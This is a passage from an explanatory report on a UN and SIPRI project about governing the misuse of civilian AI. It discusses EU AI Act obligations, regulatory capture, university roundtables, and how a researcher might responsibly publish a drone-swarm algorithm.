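Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine providers that break the rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A company that declines to sign the code must still meet the obligations in some other way.

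The criticism that such texts are vague is better founded. According to the paper, neither the EU code nor the G7's 2023 voluntary code of conduct gives much concrete guidance on which risks to put first or how to test for them, so companies have to do much of the interpretation themselves.

### Recommendations and outside evaluation

The final report recommends that AI companies be more open about their methods, support research on better ones, and make it easier for outsiders to evaluate their models. It advises companies with few resources to use online self-assessment tools or ask third parties for help. It also recommends that industry organisations spread good practice, including lessons from other safety-critical fields, and produce materials for SMEs.

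The paper recommends that states support education in responsible AI, build public capacity for independent testing, and give companies practical help. It recommends that international organisations raise awareness, coordinate their work and pool resources for countries that cannot test models themselves, with a central role for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. It also recommends that the UN's new scientific panel on AI keep peace and security permanently on its agenda.

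These proposals are mild, given that the authors conclude that self-governance is insufficient. They don't formally recommend that any state pass a law or impose a penalty. They probably wanted steps that governments could take in a bad political climate, since they stress that much of the work can begin without an international agreement. But even if governments followed all of this advice, a company that gains by cutting corners would still gain by it.

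SIPRI suggests that companies let vetted independent evaluators use their models without the safety restrictions, and improve the legal conditions for such work. This could reveal more than an audit of procedures, because an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without trying to make the model do something dangerous. Independence also matters because a company that hires its own evaluator has some influence over who does the job.

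### The risk of regulatory capture

One objection to private meetings between officials and companies is that the companies will end up shaping the rules meant for them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private interests ahead of public welfare, but also calls industry participation an important part of policymaking. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), is harsher, calling the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

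SIPRI researchers Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun address the problem for military AI in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). They explain that many states want companies involved because companies often develop and maintain the systems and can help keep rules technically realistic. States insist that they alone must make the decisions, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions. They argue that states need "informed authority", which includes the ability to set the terms on which companies take part.

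Later meetings on military AI have used much the same format as the roundtables. In September 2026, SIPRI held a closed dialogue where defence and foreign ministry officials, companies and other experts discussed how to build compliance with the laws of war into military AI (SIPRI 2026). UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) offers companies voluntary guidelines, and UNIDIR (2026) names Microsoft among the collaborators. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn that states may come to rely too heavily on industry to make military AI lawful.

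The civilian roundtables carried less risk of industry capture, because the EU paid for the project and the Council had barred it from setting new standards. The final report's conclusions also went against what the largest companies said they wanted. Industry influence is more likely in the report's description of company practice, which relies heavily on the companies' own statements and on the Frontier Model Forum's publications.

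Usual remedies for capture include building expertise inside government and having independent people review draft rules. The public testing bodies proposed in the final report would help build that expertise. According to the report, states need independent expertise so that corporate interests do not steer AI policy. Officials who could test a model themselves could also check what company representatives told them in private.

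## The meetings with university researchers on publication and teaching

Researchers have much less control over a paper or code after publishing it than a company has over its product. UNODA and SIPRI held four roundtables with faculty about how universities prepare people for careers in AI, and separate workshops for students.

### The roundtables with faculty

The best documented roundtable took place in Tallinn on 13 February 2024. According to UNODA's *AI educators, curriculum developers and governance representatives meet in Tallinn* (2024), the participants all worked in Estonia and met privately for an afternoon. They held three rounds of discussion on how much STEM students learn about ethics, technology governance and the effects of technology on society, what future students will need, and how to include responsible innovation in degrees. The organisers also asked whether courses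 on these subjects should be mandatory and how universities should resource them.

UNODA calls the discussion "spirited" but does not report anyone's answers. This omission matters most for the question about mandatory courses. The final report suggests that states encourage universities to make responsible innovation a critical part of AI curricula, but does not discuss making courses mandatory. Readers cannot tell whether the educators opposed mandatory courses or the 
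milder proposal was chosen for another reason.

The Lisbon roundtable, on 5 June 2024, followed a conference on trustworthy AI at the Instituto Superior Técnico. UNODA writes that AI experts, educators and governance representatives discussed how to fit ethics and responsible innovation into teaching, and how to prevent the misuse of civilian AI. The only outcome it reports is that the meeting "underscored the critical role of collaboration and dialogue". For the Brussels meeting on 19 November 2024, the organisers invited professors, researchers and curriculum developers to compare good practices and identify gaps, but FARI does not say what they found.

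Each of those three roundtables took place the day before a student workshop in the same city. The fourth was probably part of the New York meetings in May 2025. *Yun, Workshop on Responsible innovation in AI and Peace and Security*, an entry on the website of the Max Planck research group Humanet3, lists a New York event whose full title closely matches that of the Brussels roundtable.

The students' views in the final report come from two-day workshops for master's and doctoral students. UNODA counted 24 participants in Malmö (16–17 November 2023), 18 in Tallinn (14–15 February 2024) and 18 in Lisbon (6–7 June 2024). It also invited applications for a workshop in Brussels (20–21 November 2024), and students joined the New York workshop in May 2025. In Tallinn and Lisbon, the students did red-team and blue-team exercises, in which one side typically plays the attacker and the other the defender.

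### Why researchers seldom consider misuse

Many of the doctoral students told the organisers that it takes a lot of imagination to think of harmful uses for their work. SIPRI explains that most university laboratories do fundamental research, much of it theoretical. A mathematician who studies how moving points avoid each other may never think of drones. The organisers selected the Brussels students partly for their motivation. If they did the same elsewhere, most other students would probably find the exercise even harder.

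Applied research has more obvious potential for misuse, but professors of robotics and AI told the organisers that even applied researchers have too few means and incentives in academia to think about misuse systematically. SIPRI gives several reasons, based on the meetings in general, but does not say who suggested each one.

Large universities often have a review board that can advise on misuse, export controls and ethics, but researchers typically have to approach it themselves. SIPRI reports that it is not uncommon for scholars, especially junior ones, to skip this step, sometimes even when it is required. Assessing risks also does not help their careers, because promotion committees reward papers, and a doctoral student who spends two months assessing the risks of some software has two months less to write the next one.

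Technical degrees rarely teach students how to assess such risks. In some countries the government sets the curriculum, and elsewhere a crowded timetable leaves little room for new subjects. New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn are cited as exceptions. Three of the four helped to organise or host the project's meetings, so the faculty UNODA and SIPRI met were probably more favourable to teaching the subject than most.

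This may also explain why the authors found wide acceptance in academia that researchers should think about how their work affects society. They write that the real disagreement is over how far those effects should influence what researchers publish.

### A drone-swarm algorithm on a public repository

"Responsible publication" means considering possible misuse when deciding what research to release and how. SIPRI gives the example of a new algorithm for controlling a drone swarm. If its author posts the code on GitHub, a public website for sharing software, armed forces and criminals can download it as easily as other researchers can.

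The final report lists five measures that researchers can take short of keeping their work secret, but it does not apply them to the drone case. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist who sat on the project's advisory board, and Boulanin discuss similar measures at greater length in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026). They write that swarming research offers malicious actors more opportunities than research on surgical robots does.

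Suppose a doctoral student has written software that lets fifty drones search a forest for a missing hiker without colliding. The student has the code, the settings that made it work on real aircraft, and a paper explaining the mathematics.

Peer review would not make research less reproducible, because it only adds advice. A reviewer might notice that the software runs on cheap commercial drones and suggest holding back part of the code. The advice could easily come too late, since many researchers post their papers and code before a journal reviews them. Reviewers also tend to have the same training as the author, with the same gaps.

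The university's ethics body could check whether export controls cover the software, which might stop the student from breaking the law by accident. It could also ask someone who knows about security. These checks take time, but other researchers lose nothing unless the body recommends restrictions. The body might struggle to judge a swarm algorithm, though, because according to Righetti and Boulanin, university support is generally very high-level and seldom addresses robotics.

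Leaving out sensitive details would give more protection. The student could publish the mathematics and the simulation results but keep back the settings for real aircraft. SIPRI points to a precedent in the experiment on toxic molecules mentioned earlier, whose authors published its general logic without the full details. An armed group without engineers might then fail to get the swarm into the air, while a well-funded army could probably work out the settings for itself. The cost in reproducibility is high. If another laboratory's drones crashed, its researchers could not tell whether the method was wrong or their own settings were. (SIPRI also mentions differential privacy here, a technique that protects individuals' data, but a swarm algorithm may not involve any.)

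If the student released a version with reduced functionality, such as software limited to five drones, other researchers could confirm that five drones avoid each other. They could not confirm the main claim, that the method works for fifty. Anyone who can read the code could also find the limit and change it. The student could make this harder by releasing a compiled version, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read, though that would also hide the method from honest researchers.

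Checking collaborators protects whatever the student decides not to publish, but it does not help if the code is already on GitHub. A partner laboratory with the full code could pass it to a weapons maker, so the student should find out who funds the laboratory before sending anything. The check does not make the work harder to reproduce, because trusted partners who receive the full version can repeat the experiment. Laboratories without the contacts to get the full version would have to accept the result without testing it.

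Peer reviewers and ethics bodies can recommend restraint, but this hinders an attacker only if the student withholds something, and withholding makes the work harder to verify. For this algorithm, a reasonable compromise might be to publish the mathematics and the simulation code, and give the flight settings only to laboratories that identify themselves and explain how they would use them.

How much caution is justified also depends on how finished the work is. Righetti and Boulanin suggest rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two numbers. A theoretical paper on swarming might get 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, a total of 6, while a polished software package might get 3 for both, a total of 9. Their key recommends drastic action for scores of 6 to 9 but only some risk reduction for scores of 4 to 6, so both recommendations apply to the theoretical paper. A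 laboratory would have to choose between them before using the method.

### The case for openness

Righetti and Boulanin defend openness because open publications and software help newcomers enter the field, let scientists reproduce each other's results and speed up the development of reliable systems. In the drone example, an outside researcher who can read all the code might find a fault that would send a drone into a crowd.

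However, outsiders do not always check. Righetti and Boulanin mention an attempt by unknown people to insert a backdoor into XZ Utils, open software distributed with Linux. They also report that most users of the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of open tools, admit that they invest too little in cybersecurity.

People also disagree about which uses count as harmful. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, an open-source flight program, to build kamikaze drones. Righetti and Boulanin note that military use is not necessarily misuse, and write in IEEE Spectrum that open technology has arguably empowered Ukrainians defending their country. According to SIPRI, several European countries have reconsidered dual-use risks since the Russian invasion. Germany began to rethink the clauses that keep some universities out of military research, and the European Commission proposed allowing dual-use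 projects in the EU research programme that starts in 2028. A student who asks whether an army's interest in the swarm is a problem may therefore get a different answer now than in 2020.

The debate about open AI models is mostly about a few companies with large budgets. In robotics, thousands of small laboratories make the decisions, and Righetti and Boulanin want professional societies to help them. A society could sort research into risk categories similar to biologists' biosafety levels. Low-risk work would need no screening, high-risk work would need extra precautions, and journals and conferences would refuse work in an "unacceptable" category. The riskiest code would come under the graduated access described earlier, which is already common in the gene synthesis industry.

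The two authors acknowledge that laboratories, companies or governments could abuse such rules to close off their research. They also propose keeping a record of actual misuse. This seems the most useful first step, since a society can hardly assign risk categories sensibly without knowing which kinds of published work people have used to cause harm.

The robotics article presents self-regulation partly as a way to pre-empt counterproductive regulation by states or international bodies. A roboticist could read it as advice on how to avoid government regulation. The final report, which Boulanin co-wrote, is more sceptical of self-governance. The two positions differ in emphasis but are compatible, because the article leaves room for "possibly regulation".

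### The meetings in New York and Seoul

The New York meetings brought researchers and students together with UN officials. On 7 May 2025, New York University hosted researchers, diplomats and others for a tour of its robotics centre and a panel on the misuse of civilian AI. SIPRI lists Boulanin, Stoyanovich, Peter Asaro of The New School and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University among the speakers.

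A two-day workshop followed. On 8 May, according to UNODA, participants discussed how to teach dual-use risks in technical degrees and shared examples from their own teaching. The next day they met Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies; Adedeji Ebo, UNODA's deputy head; and Maritza Chan Valverde, who chaired the First Committee.

The meeting addressed the gap between researchers and governance that Vignard had described at the panel the previous October. Neither organiser's notice includes what the officials asked the researchers or what they offered to do afterwards. A First Committee chair can encourage diplomats to listen to scientists, but member states decide what the committee adopts.

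UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* describes a session that UNODA joined with Google DeepMind and Seoul National University on 27 September 2025, at the Conference on Robot Learning in Seoul. The session covered foundation models for robotics, which are large AI models that can control many kinds of robot and perform many tasks. Ovink spoke alongside Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind, Sowon Hahn of Seoul National University and Chihyung Jeon of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. They discussed human–robot interaction, fairness and governance as well as misuse, and called for ethical frameworks that take account of where people use a robot.

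The subject matters for publication because these general models make it harder to treat university research as too theoretical to misuse. Righetti and Boulanin describe them as increasingly "misuse-ready" because adapting them takes less engineering. The setting probably helped too, since robotics conferences also attract people who have never thought about disarmament, whereas students had to apply for the project's workshops. On 13 October, Ovink continued this outreach by visiting Princeton University's programme on science and global security, whose researchers already work on arms control.

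### The handbook and the recommendations to academia

The main teaching product of these meetings is the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, which Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer wrote and UNODA published on 31 July 2025. It collects basic knowledge and methods for understanding, evaluating and reducing the risk that people will misuse civilian AI. Teachers can use it in courses, and readers can use it on their own.

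UNODA writes that the organisers tested and developed teaching materials with practitioners and based the handbook on that work. They had also promised that the results of the Tallinn roundtable would inform the handbook. The notices record little of what participants concluded, so outsiders cannot trace a particular exercise or piece of advice to a particular meeting.

The practical part is a 21-page chapter, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), described in its subtitle as "a how-to guide". According to SIPRI, the handbook also proposes activities that professors can use with their students. Another tool is a list of the qualities of responsible AI, which should be safe, secure, legal, ethical, trustworthy, and socially desirable and sustainable. A teacher could apply the list to the swarm software, asking for example whether it is secure against someone trying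 to take over the drones.

There is no public evidence from 2026 so far that a university or company has used the handbook, though lecturers may have borrowed an exercise without announcing it. Righetti and Boulanin recommend the project's teaching materials to robotics teachers, but Boulanin helped write them, so this is not evidence of independent use.

The final report's recommendations to academia rely mostly on persuasion. SIPRI asks senior academics, especially tenured professors, to set an example in their own research, since they have the most freedom over what they study and how they publish. It also asks them to discuss misuse in technical classes, where students can look for technical remedies, and to bring students together with social scientists and lawyers. They could encourage responsible innovation among their peers through peer review, calls for papers and prizes, and university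 leaders could make it a criterion for promotion.

The promotion criterion is the strongest of these proposals because it would reward work that researchers now have a reason to skip. The final report identifies review boards' dependence on researchers coming forward as a problem but does not recommend any change to the boards. A university could require a short consultation before anyone releases code in a few sensitive areas, such as swarming.

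Righetti and Boulanin also suggest that funding agencies require grant applicants to assess the risks of their work, which would reach researchers who would never volunteer. Researchers would then have to think about misuse before starting a project, when they can still change its design. They would probably treat some of these assessments as paperwork, particularly if nobody at the agency knew enough about robotics to question the answers.
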